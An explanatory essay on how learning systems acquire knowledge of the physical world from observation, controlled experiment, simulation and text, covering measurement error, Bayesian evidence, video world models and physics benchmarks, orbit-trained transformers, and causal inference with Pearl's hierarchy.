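# Observation, experiment and simulation as sources of AI systems' knowledge of the physical world

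## How evidence about the physical world reaches a learning system

A learning system is a computer program that adjusts its own settings to fit data, rather than just following rules a programmer wrote. Examples include chatbots, weather models and robot controllers. Such a system's information about the physical world comes only from the data people give it, the assumptions its designers built into it and, if it controls instruments or machines, the tests it runs itself.

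The data originally come from people observing the world, experimenting on it, and simulating it on computers. Much of the training material for the largest models is text, which contains secondhand accounts of all three. Each of these methods can reveal some things but not others, and each has its own kinds of error.

### Observation, experiment, simulation and text

Observation means recording what happens without setting the conditions. In a controlled experiment, someone deliberately sets one or more conditions, holds the others fixed or randomises them, and measures the result. Simulation means computing what a system would do from a model of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) illustrates the first two with a berry. Looking at it on the vine and noting its colour is observation, while pressing out the juice and adding reagents that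 reveal copper is an experiment.

Some research falls between observation and experiment. To see inside the Great Pyramid at Giza, a team placed detectors around it and recorded cosmic rays that had passed through the stone. The team arranged the apparatus, as experimenters do, but the rays occurred naturally. The distinction between observation and experiment matters mainly because of confounders, which are unrecorded common causes that make two things vary together. Setting a condition helps rule out confounders because the experimenter knows what made the condition vary.

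A simulation works out the consequences of the modeller's assumptions without any contact with the object under study. Any gap between those consequences and the object's real behaviour is model error. *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) calls simulation "structured guesswork". Physicists often combine simulation with observation. Aframe, a neural network that searches for gravitational waves in LIGO detector data, learned from millions of waves simulated from theory and mixed with real detector noise. The waves were simulated because catalogues of real events contain far fewer examples.

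Text is a heavily compressed report of what someone else observed, tested or computed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares the rate of speech, about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, with the roughly one billion bits per second that the human senses take in. (One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) Scientific papers compress further because researchers present a search full of dead ends as a single story and leave out the failed experiments. A model trained on published papers therefore gets a skewed sample, mostly of what worked.

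Language alone can convey a surprising amount about the physical world. People born blind learn from it how animals look, and Xie and Alanwar report that blind and sighted people largely agree in their judgements of shape, texture and size, but differ most on colour. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) propose a similar explanation for what language models know. People pool the experience they gain through their bodies and senses in a shared language, and a language model learns a statistical approximation of that pooled experience. They present this as a mathematical theory and do not claim to have confirmed it by experiment.

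Philosophers also dispute whether the words of such a model refer to anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Mandelkern and Linzen with one reply to the sceptics. People who have never seen the Andromeda galaxy can still talk about it because they belong to a community that has long used the name, and a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise describes a view on which books, testimony and scientific practice can pass reference along. The dispute matters less for questions of evidence than it might seem, because a model could refer to Andromeda and still have no evidence about it beyond what astronomers wrote down.

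### From an event to a trained model

When a ball falls 2 m onto a hard floor, it spins, pushes air aside and makes a noise as it lands. An electronic timer that responds only to the release and the impact shows 0.64 seconds and records nothing else about the fall.

Measurements may also include effects from the instrument, its surroundings or the observer. When the physiologist Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres, the heavy footsteps of his teacher A. V. Hill on the stairs outside shook the equipment and showed up in the data. Astronomers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries pressed a button when they saw a star pass a crosshair in the telescope, so each recorded time depended partly on the astronomer's reaction time, which differed from one observer to the next.

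Strictly, the 0.64 on the display is a fact about the timer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes such instrument readings from measurement results, which are claims about the object, usually with an uncertainty attached. Getting from the reading to the result requires assuming that the clock runs at the right rate, that the height really is 2 m, and that air resistance is negligible. A measuring rod lengthens as it warms, so a careful experimenter corrects the height with the equation for thermal expansion, and the correction adds its own uncertainty. The result therefore depends on theory before any learning starts.

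People then decide which numbers to keep. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, up to thirty million collisions happen every second. Electronics discard all but about one in four thousand within microseconds, leaving about 7,500 a second for software to sift further. As Smidt notes, physicists there also store a small random sample of events that the filter did not select, to guard against hidden bias. Robert Millikan was less scrupulous when he measured the charge of the electron with drops of oil. In April 1912, he wrote "Publish" beside the data for one drop, then calculated the charge, found it out of line with his other values, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or his reason for omitting it, and a system could not recover the result by training on his published drops.

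People who compile datasets change the data again when they fill gaps, convert scales and merge records. A single climate dataset may combine records from ice cores, tree rings and ships' logbooks. This makes the data more useful when done well, but poor processing adds patterns that a learning system cannot tell from real ones.

Woodward (1989) distinguishes data, which are roughly what registers on a recording device, from phenomena, which are stable and general features of the world. For example, it is a phenomenon that lead melts at about 327.5 °C, while the individual thermometer readings that scatter around that figure are data. A learning system trains on data and may not learn the phenomenon.

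Information can be lost even in the last step, when designers convert the numbers into a form the model can process. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. They divided each coordinate, which ran from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, into 7,000 bins. Each bin was about 2 million kilometres wide, but this rounding did less harm than losing the order of the bins. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network starts with every bin as an arbitrary symbol, so it has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. After training on 20 billion of these symbols, it had learned only a rough map of space. The best linear estimate of position from its internal representations accounted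 for 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clumps.

### Bayes' rule and prior assumptions

How much should a number that has survived this journey change a learner's beliefs? Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the answer. The probability of a hypothesis after the data equals its probability before, multiplied by how probable the hypothesis made the data, and divided by how probable the data were overall:

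P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

H is the hypothesis, D the data, and the vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior probability. For two rival hypotheses the overall probability of the data cancels out, which leaves a ratio:

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The data affect the odds only through the first bracket. If both hypotheses made the result equally probable, that bracket equals 1 and the odds do not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis "by undermining its competitors". A measurement is therefore informative only if the rival hypotheses predict different results for it.

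For example, one timing of the falling ball is easily enough to tell the Earth from the Moon, where the same drop would take about 1.6 seconds. It is barely enough to tell the pole from the equator, since gravity differs between them by half a percent and the fall times by less than two thousandths of a second. Without air, heavy and light balls fall alike, so even a million timings would give no information about the ball's mass.

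When several patterns fit the data equally well, a system's prior assumptions determine which one it learns. Every learner has such assumptions, even if nobody wrote them down, because its design makes some patterns easier to fit than others, a tendency researchers call inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, if any pattern at all could have produced the data, no learning method does better than another on average, so a method can do well only in some kinds of world.

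Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, and Newton derived those ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Both accounts give the same next point on an ordinary orbit, so a record of orbits is not evidence for one over the other. Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted positions in solar systems outside its training set almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to output forces and searched for a formula that matched its outputs. The formulas they found made no physical sense and differed between samples of simulated solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not include distance. The data may be partly responsible, because the path of a light planet hardly depends on the planet's own mass, which appears in the force law, but that would not explain why distance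 was missing.

Liu and colleagues got a different outcome by changing the design. They fed in the coordinates as plain numbers, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, the network's internal activity accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions and about 90% of the variation in the forces. With only two positions, it accounted for about 90% for the ellipse and 99.9% for the forces. The orbits followed the same physical law throughout, and the number of positions the researchers allowed determined which description the network captured better. They already knew when they chose that number that Newton's equation needs only the last two positions. The ellipse-fitting version also predicted better over long stretches, so a developer who selected for accuracy alone would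 have chosen it over the force-based one.

People still disagree about how much a reasoner with strong priors could infer from very little data, such as a short video of a falling apple.

### What a hundred drops are worth

A learner can estimate the strength of gravity, g, by timing a falling ball. The distance fallen in time t is h = ½gt², so g = 2h/t². A height of 2 m and a time of 0.64 seconds give about 9.8 metres per second squared. If the timing is uncertain by 0.01 seconds, or about 1.6% of the fall time, g is uncertain by about 3%, because the formula squares the time. One drop therefore gives g as 9.8 ± 0.3 metres per second squared.

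More drops reduce some kinds of error but not others. Random error differs from one measurement to the next, so it averages out. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so a hundred drops cut the timing error tenfold, to 0.001 seconds, and give g to within 0.3%.

Systematic error is the same each time, so repetition does not remove it. If the timer always stops 0.01 seconds late, every drop appears to take about 0.65 seconds, and g comes out near 9.5. If the readings also scatter randomly, averaging them reduces the scatter but not the timer's error. The experimenter then reports 9.51 ± 0.03, which is wrong by ten times the stated uncertainty. Similarly, if a thousand web pages copy a wrong constant from one handbook, a learner that counts them as independent readings will be very confident in the wrong value.

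An experimenter can correct for the lag by also timing drops from a different height. A drop from 0.5 m takes half as long, about 0.32 seconds, and is affected by the same lag. Subtracting the short time from the long one removes the lag, so a hundred drops at each height, with the same random scatter as before, give g to about 0.9% despite the faulty timer. But the experimenter has to suspect a constant lag to try this.

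Information theory provides a way to measure these gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formula from the measurement scientist Ludwik Finkelstein, in which the information that a reading y conveys about a state x is log[p(x | y) / p(x)], the logarithm of the factor by which the reading multiplies the probability of that state. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and halving the range of plausible values gives one bit. A hundred drops narrow the range ten times further than one drop does, which adds log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. The first drop alone would have given about 3 bits to somebody who knew only that g lay between 5 and 15. Gaining another 3.3 bits after the hundredth drop would take ten thousand drops in all, or a single drop with a timer a hundred times as precise as the original. For a learner that trusts the late timer, the formula becomes negative at the true value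 of g, because each further drop lowers the probability the learner assigns to that value.

The three sources compare roughly as follows.

| Source | Cost | Speed | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Low per record once the instrument exists | The pace of events | Whatever happens, including things nobody can stage, such as colliding black holes | Confounders; selective recording |
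| Controlled experiment | Usually the highest per result | Set-up time plus however long the process takes | Conditions that somebody can create and chooses to test | Systematic error in the apparatus; results that fail to hold outside the laboratory |
| Simulation | Mostly computing, after the work of building the model | Often faster than the real process, much slower at fine detail | Anything the model can represent, including cases that never occur | Model error, which recurs in every run |

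## Observation and what models learn from it

Most training data for learning systems come from observation, mainly because it is cheap. Once installed, a camera keeps recording falling leaves, braking cars and spreading puddles at almost no extra cost. People also film far more for their own purposes than any laboratory could stage. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) presents a video model of the same name that learned mainly from internet video. A survey, *World Models* (2026), reports that the model trained on more than a million hours of footage.

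For some subjects, observation is the only option. Astronomers cannot add mass to a star to see whether it burns faster, so they compare stars that already differ in mass. Researchers also cannot control earthquakes, ocean currents or the past weather on which forecasting models train.

### Gaps in the record

Observers have to wait for events to happen, and they may never see rare conditions. Suppose a river has the same probability p of flooding on any day, independently of other days. The probability of seeing no flood in n days is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. If a camera films the river for 3,000 days without a flood, that is good evidence only against floods more frequent than about once in 1,000 days. The river could still flood once every four years on average, and the footage would not show how far the water would spread.

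A large dataset may also cover only a narrow range of conditions. Under everyday loads, a steel spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it, and a model trained on measurements at those loads would fit them almost perfectly. But the measurements don't show how much weight would permanently deform the spring.

Every sensor responds to some variables and misses others. A hot pan looks like a cold one on ordinary video. A ball dropped from 2 m reaches the floor at about 6.3 metres per second, so it travels about 26 cm per frame at 24 frames per second. The impact lasts a few thousandths of a second and usually falls between frames. A variable that the sensor misses sometimes affects others that it records. A solid ball and a thin-shelled hollow one can look identical in a photograph, but the solid ball accelerates at about 3.5 metres per second squared when rolling down a 30-degree slope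 and the hollow one at about 2.9, so the difference is visible on video.

People also choose what to record and what to share. Suppose that one in five dropped phones cracks, and that people post one in a hundred of the drops that end in a crack but only one in ten thousand of the others. About 96% of the drops online would then show a cracked phone. Collecting more clips would not help, because people would select the new clips in the same way. Even a record without these gaps shows correlation rather than causation, a problem that controlled experiments address.

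### How a model learns from video

Training on video needs no human labels, because the film itself contains the answers. The training program takes a clip, say of a ball rolling towards the edge of a table, and hides part of it. The hidden part may be the later frames or patches in the middle. A neural network computes a guess at the hidden part from the rest, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The program then scores the guess, for example by its mean squared error:

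L = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the brightness that the network predicted for pixel i, aᵢ is the actual brightness, and N is the number of pixels. The program uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would lower L, makes those changes, and moves on to the next clip. Predictions in which the ball hangs in mid-air past the edge give a high L, so over many clips the weights shift towards values that make the predicted ball fall. The network learns about gravity only as far as this improves its pixel predictions.

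Scoring predictions by squared error causes trouble when the future is uncertain. Suppose a ball hits a peg and is equally likely to bounce left or right, and the picture has one pixel on each side. If the network predicts left, its summed squared error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average. If it predicts half brightness for both pixels, the error is always 0.5. The network therefore scores best by predicting a blur that never occurs.

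Many current video generators avoid the blur by using diffusion. During training, the program adds random noise to real clips and the network learns to remove it. To generate a video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, producing one sharp future out of the many possible ones.

V-JEPA 2 predicts representations of video, which are lists of numbers, rather than pixels. One network, the encoder, computes representations of the visible patches of a clip, and a second network uses them to predict the representations of the hidden patches. The predictions are scored by their distance from target representations, which come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that processes the whole clip. Without precautions such as the slow updating, the encoder could output the same numbers for every clip, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Because the representations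 need not preserve details such as the flutter of every leaf, the model can learn mainly what is predictable.

According to *World Models*, V-JEPA 2 identified the action correctly in 77.3% of clips on a standard test of motion understanding. Fewer than 62 additional hours of robot video were enough to adapt it for planning a robot arm's movements. But the model can plan only with what its representations retain. If they omit a detail that later matters, such as a thin film of oil on the floor, its predictions will omit it too.

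### Testing video models on physics

A generated video can look real and still show impossible events, so researchers have built tests that compare such videos with real experiments. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called Physics-IQ, which has 66 experiments in solid mechanics, fluids, heat, optics and magnetism. The researchers filmed two runs of each experiment from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds, or just the last frame of that clip, usually with a written description of the set-up, and has to generate the remaining five seconds.

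The real footage had flaws of its own. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the 198 videos used for scoring. They found unclear or wrong descriptions for 69 of them, and in 59 they found movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. In one case a tennis ball rolled out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, and the description gave no idea of its speed, so even a person could not have said what would happen. The team rewrote the descriptions, masked the stray movement and changed the score. For each video the new score is

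S = ¼ [min(1, E₂/E) + Σ min(1, Oₖ/Oₖ,₂)]

E is the pixel error of the generated video against the first take of the experiment, and E₂ is the error of the second take against the first. The three quantities Oₖ measure how far the moving regions of the generated and real videos overlap. One is based only on where things move, another on where and when, and the last on where and how much. Oₖ,₂ is the same overlap for the second take. A score of 100% therefore means the generated video matches the first take as closely as a repeat of the real experiment does.

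These corrections changed the ranking of the six generators that Rädsch and colleagues tested. Wan 2.2, an open model from China, dropped from first place to third. Its score fell the most when they removed the stray movement, so part of its lead had come from matching movement that was irrelevant to the physics.

Scores on the corrected test rose quickly during 2026. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports a top score of 45.5% among 17 models in mid-September. By November, O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2026), in *K2V*, had reached 55.0% with a system that uses a language model for the physics. The table shows results for models that start from a single image.

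| System | Score (%) | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | 32.2 | Video generator without help |
| StrucPhysVideo | 45.5 | Highest of 17 models in mid-September |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 | 54.7 when software picks the best of eight attempts |
| FLUX 3 [large] | 51.1 | 54.7 when software picks the best of eight attempts |
| Wan2.2-5B with K2V | 50.0 | About a third of the size of Wan2.2-14B |
| Wan2.2-14B with K2V | 55.0 | One attempt per scene |

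In K2V, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash predicts in words, from the first image, how the scene will develop over the next five seconds. It then instructs an image editor to draw the scene at a few important moments, and checks each drawing before continuing. The video model Wan2.2 only fills in the motion between the drawings. K2V uses all of these models without retraining them and has no physics simulator.

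The jump from 32.2% to 55.0% suggests that much of the physics missing from the video generator was already available in a model trained largely on text. Part of the gain may come instead from K2V freezing the picture once the plan has the scene at rest, which prevents spurious motion. But *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its method raised Wan2.2-14B from 38.3% to 44.9% by guiding it through a sequence of events, although these figures use the original scoring and so aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

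More footage may not be enough to close the gap. When a row of dominoes falls, each one depends on the one before, so predicting the last requires a long chain of calculations. O'Mahony and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, in diffusion models that process all frames at once, the number of network layers limits how many dependent steps the model can carry out, however long the clip. If this limit is what holds the generators back, they would fail on long chains of events whatever footage they were trained on. K2V avoids the limit by planning one moment at a time.

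A score of 55% measures resemblance to particular recordings, which is an imperfect measure of physical accuracy because a video may closely resemble the original while its objects move wrongly. *RigidBench* (2026) compared eight generators on both visual similarity and object motion. Wan 2.2 produced the frames most similar to the reference videos. The two versions of Seedance 2.0 produced the least similar frames, but their objects followed the correct paths most closely.

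Other tests therefore measure the motion itself. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) describes 40 tasks in which software extracts quantities such as positions and angles from a generated video and checks whether they obey the relevant physical law. The eight video generators it covers did better at keeping a scene coherent from frame to frame than at passing these checks.

*CaliBench* (2026) tests whether video models reproduce the probabilities of chance events. One of its scenes is a Galton board, on which a ball bounces down through rows of pegs into one of several bins. Because the ball can land in any bin, a single video can't show whether a model has the probabilities right. The test therefore has each model generate 32 videos of every scene and compares the spread of outcomes with the one physics predicts. Some videos failed before there was an outcome to count. In one, Google's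 Veo 3.1 started with a single ball and then showed several.

Motamed and colleagues concluded in 2025 that models may be able to learn certain physical principles from observation alone, though large difficulties remain. The newer results fit that view, but the best of them rely on language as well as video, so they are weak evidence about what models can learn from observation alone.

### A model trained on planetary orbits

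With real video, it is hard to tell whether a model's errors come from not having learned the physics or from problems with cameras, lighting or descriptions. Vafa and colleagues avoided these problems in their orbit study by simulating 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws, so they knew exactly which laws had produced the data. Each system had up to ten planets and 1,000 recorded positions, spaced either a week or six months apart. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even in new systems.

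The researchers then tested whether the network had organised its knowledge as Newton did. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, together called the state, determine what happens next. Someone who thinks in terms of the state should also use it when learning something new from a few examples. If two orbits have nearly the same state, what holds for one should hold for the other.

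For the test, which they call an inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the correct answer was a different simple function of the state. They retrained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and recorded its answers for orbits it had not trained on. For every pair of orbits, they then measured how well the answer for one predicted the answer for the other across the 100 copies. For comparison, they did the same with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as input.

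If the network had used the state, its pattern of answers would have matched the oracle's, but the match was poor. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly identical ones.

A parallel experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn just enough to predict what comes next. Transformers trained on game records chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. The researchers also retrained a network to output the whole board. The boards it produced often had pieces of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board, and a network needs to know only which moves are legal to predict the next one.

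In a second test on the orbits, Vafa and colleagues retrained the network to output gravitational forces. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's values elsewhere were poor. Their search for a formula behind the network's outputs returned a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of simulated systems. The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to the oracle's outputs, so the search was not at fault.

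Little can be learned from an orbit about a light planet's own mass, so the researchers included two true force values from each test orbit in the training data. These values were enough to determine the constant part of the force, which left only the effect of distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. In the formula for that network, the force fell exponentially with distance instead of as the inverse square.

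In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said that scientists already use predictive models for compounds that nobody has made, where they cannot check the answer against a known law. Even for basic mechanics, he said, "there seems to be a long way to go".

Critics have questioned both the network and the test. Liu and colleagues blamed the network's design and, as described earlier, got forces out of a redesigned one. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argued in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that the test's retraining had destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal.

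To check this, they left the network's weights unchanged and looked for the force in its internal activity. They used a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers with the same weights at every moment. On 50 sets of solar systems unlike those in the training data, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. A readout from the raw positions reached only 0.45, so some of the match came from the network's own computation. After full retraining by Vafa and colleagues' method, the correlation was 0.05.

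Internò and colleagues traced the loss to the retraining data. The stars in the original simulations had many masses, but those in the retraining set all had the same mass. Retraining on this set weakened the signals for speed and distance inside the network and left those for mass intact, so the network could no longer produce a law that depends on distance.

Retraining can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tried both methods on networks trained to predict simulated supernova explosions, which they did badly. The readout from the unchanged networks gave weak correlations, about 0.2 at most. Full retraining produced a correlation of 0.71, because the network learned the new task during the test.

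This is a serious objection to the claim that the orbit network contained no Newtonian physics. It doesn't establish that the network used Newton's law, though. Vafa and colleagues had pointed out in their original paper that a readout can find information which the network never uses. There is also a simple mathematical reason for caution. When the time steps Δt are short, a planet's acceleration is approximately

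a ≈ (x₍ₜ₊₁₎ − 2xₜ + x₍ₜ₋₁₎) / Δt²

where the three x's are consecutive positions. This is itself a weighted sum. A network that predicts the next position by extending an ellipse therefore has most of what a linear readout needs to recover the acceleration, and with it the force, without ever using the inverse-square law. That may be why the ellipse-fitting network of Liu and colleagues still accounted for about 90% of the variation in the forces.

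The original result still matters to anyone who wants to use such a model, because retraining on a small dataset is a common way to adapt a model to a new task. Here, retraining produced wrong forces, regardless of what the network had contained before.

### Physics learned from text

A language model can learn Newton's law from textbooks instead of rediscovering it from orbits. By 2026 the best models could also apply such theory very skilfully. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished problems from current theoretical physics, each with a numerical answer that nobody could guess or look up. Most required adapting a known method to a new case. A world expert would typically need a day or less to solve one, and experts in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer.

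The researchers gave the problems to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, in this case to search the web and run programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest of the five agents solved 21. The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists who had supplied the problems, they learned that the mistakes were in the specialists' own solutions.

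Without web access, Astra and Opus 5.5 each still solved 46 problems. One problem uses notation that a human could not follow without reading a particular earlier paper, and models solved it from memory. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. They ran each agent only once per condition, so small differences between scores mean little. Some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the researchers cannot rule out that answers leaked to the companies that train the models.

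Models score lower on tests that grade their reasoning as well as their results. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had five models derive published results and work out what would follow if some theoretical condition were different. The models completed between 49% and 68% of the derivations and, without outside material, between 19% and 74% of the problems on altered theories. Even with tools, they made conceptual errors and left out steps.

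With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which was the reverse of the others. The agent is given a curve and must find a differential equation that would produce it, much as a physicist might try to find the law behind a set of measurements. None of the agents solved this problem. Its wording involves a play on terms, so one failure proves little.

Vafa and colleagues had tried something similar with three language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They told the models that the numbers were positions of a planet orbiting a sun. They also gave an unnamed "outcome", which was the gravitational force, for 10 of 450 moments and asked for the rest. In the example they print, at one of those 10 moments the planet is 27.0 times as far from its sun as the Earth is from ours, and the outcome is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. At the last of the 450 moments, the distance is 25.6 in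 the same units. Anyone who suspected an inverse-square law could multiply the earlier outcome by (27.0/25.6)² to get about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The models' training text surely contained Newton's law many times, but most of their predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

TheoPhysEval shows that models can work out unpublished consequences of existing theory. These can include facts that nobody has measured. For example, how long an unbuilt pendulum would take to swing follows from its length and the known strength of gravity. Other unmeasured facts do not follow from the theory, and a perfect score on calculations is no evidence that a model knows them.

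In one of the 50 problems, the agent has to calculate how quickly axions, hypothetical particles that might make up dark matter, would turn into light inside a solid material. The problem gives the strength of the axion's interaction with light, and the agent calculates the rate for axion masses of 25 and 15 electronvolts. Theory gives a rate for each mass, but it does not determine which mass is correct, how strong the interaction really is, or whether axions exist.

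## Controlled experiments and what they add

An engineer is studying a machine that contains a pump and a fan. Once a day, she notes whether each is running. Over many years each runs half the time, and the two are in the same state (both on or both off) on 80% of days. Call the pump's state X and the fan's state Y. At least three causal models fit her log:

- The pump drives the fan. The pump runs half the time, and the fan matches it 80% of the time.
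- The fan drives the pump in the same way.
- A hidden thermostat controls both. It is on half the time, and the pump and the fan each match it, independently, about 88.7% of the time. They then agree with each other with probability 0.887² + 0.113², or about 80%.

Under each of these models, both machines run on 40% of days, neither runs on 40%, and each runs alone on 10%, so another thousand years of notes would not change the odds between them.

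To learn more, the engineer has to intervene. She disconnects the pump from whatever normally controls it and runs it from a battery, which is the intervention do(X = yes). Later she can do the same with the fan. The models predict different results:

| Causal model | Chance that the fan runs under do(X = yes) | Chance that the pump runs under do(Y = yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Pump drives fan | 80% | 50% |
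| Fan drives pump | 50% | 80% |
| Thermostat controls both | 50% | 50% |

If the fan runs in 16 of 20 trials with the pump forced on, the odds that the pump drives the fan rise about 47-fold against either rival explanation. If it runs in only about half of the trials, the engineer can rule out the pump driving the fan, but she can't tell whether the fan drives the pump or a thermostat controls both. Forcing the fan on would settle that. A result between 50% and 80% would suggest a mixture, such as a thermostat plus a weak direct link.

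### Confounders and randomisation

The thermostat is a confounder, and confounders can make something harmful look beneficial. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an invented drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, all of the resistant patients survive and none of the others do. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

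Doctors cannot see resistance, but 95% of resistant patients have high blood pressure and nobody else does. They give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest. In their records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of those untreated. But if everybody took the drug, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The records are misleading because resistance makes patients more likely both to get the drug and to survive.

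A randomised trial avoids this problem. Researchers toss a coin for each patient to decide who gets the drug. The toss is unrelated to resistance, so both groups contain about the same share of resistant patients, and survival comes out near 25% and 40%. Experimenters can hold fixed only the conditions they know about, whereas randomisation also guards against confounders nobody has thought of.

Chance differences between the groups remain, but they shrink as the groups grow. By a standard formula, an experiment with two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ if each group has

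n = 16σ² / δ²

members, where σ is the standard deviation of individual results. A difference half as large as σ takes 64 members per group, and one a quarter as large takes 256.

A trial's average can also hide differences between patients. When the doctors treat mostly people with high blood pressure, about 44% of all patients survive, which is more than if they treated everybody or nobody. Doctors who saw only the average effect might abandon a drug that saves lives when they give it to the right patients.

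### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns which things occur together, such as what share of the patients who took the drug survived. In the example, this share, P(Y | X), is 74%. Doing concerns the effect of an intervention, P(Y | do(X)), which is 25%.

Imagining concerns what would have happened to particular individuals if something had been different. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate these figures because they had written the causal model themselves. No trial can measure them directly, since nobody can go back and treat a patient who died untreated.

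Even a perfect trial can leave open whether a drug affects individual patients. Suppose half the patients survive in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have survived. A larger trial would not distinguish these possibilities, because both produce 50% survival in each group.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem. One level "collapses" to a lower one if complete, error-free data from the lower level would answer every question at the higher level. They showed that this almost never happens, meaning that if someone drew a causal model at random from all those with the same recorded variables, using any smooth probability distribution, the chance of drawing one with a collapse would be zero.

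In some systems, such as one where Y always copies X exactly, experiments answer every question about what would have happened under different circumstances. Such systems have zero probability but are still possible, just as a dart has zero probability of hitting any one exact point on a board but still lands somewhere. Observations alone, however, never answer every question about the effects of interventions. For any system, some other causal model produces the same observations but responds differently to an intervention, so more observational data or computing power does not help.

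Some higher-level questions may still be answerable from observation. The theorem guarantees only that at least one cannot be answered this way, and it applies to a learner that knows nothing else about how the system works.

### Causal conclusions from observation

With extra assumptions, a learner can often work out the effect of an intervention from observations alone. One method is to adjust for a recorded variable. Suppose the hospital also recorded blood pressure, Z, and that nothing else affected both the doctors' choices and survival. Then

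P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over the values of Z. About 24% of patients have high blood pressure, and all of those who take the drug survive. Among the other 76%, about 1.6% of those who take it survive. The weighted average is 25%, the same as in the randomised trial. But the records can't confirm that doctors used no other relevant information. If they had also favoured younger patients, who recover more often anyway, the formula would give the wrong answer.

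The calculation needs accurate observations as well as correct assumptions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a proof that causal knowledge guarantees nothing if a chatbot's estimates of how often things occur are wrong. A learner that used the right formula but estimated that half of patients had high blood pressure would predict 51% survival.

With three or more variables, correlations can sometimes reveal the direction of an influence. Suppose that flat batteries and empty fuel tanks occur independently. Among cars that won't start, those with a full tank are more likely to have a flat battery. This pattern indicates that the battery and the tank both affect whether the car starts. Correlations can't distinguish some other structures. If A affects B and B affects C, the pattern is the same as when C affects B and B affects A, or when B affects both A and C.

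Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) explain in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* that this method assumes no common causes are hidden. It also assumes "faithfulness", meaning that influences never cancel so exactly that a real link leaves no correlation. A good heating system breaks this assumption. Cold weather cools a house directly but also makes the heating work harder, so the indoor temperature stays the same and appears unrelated to both the weather and the heating.

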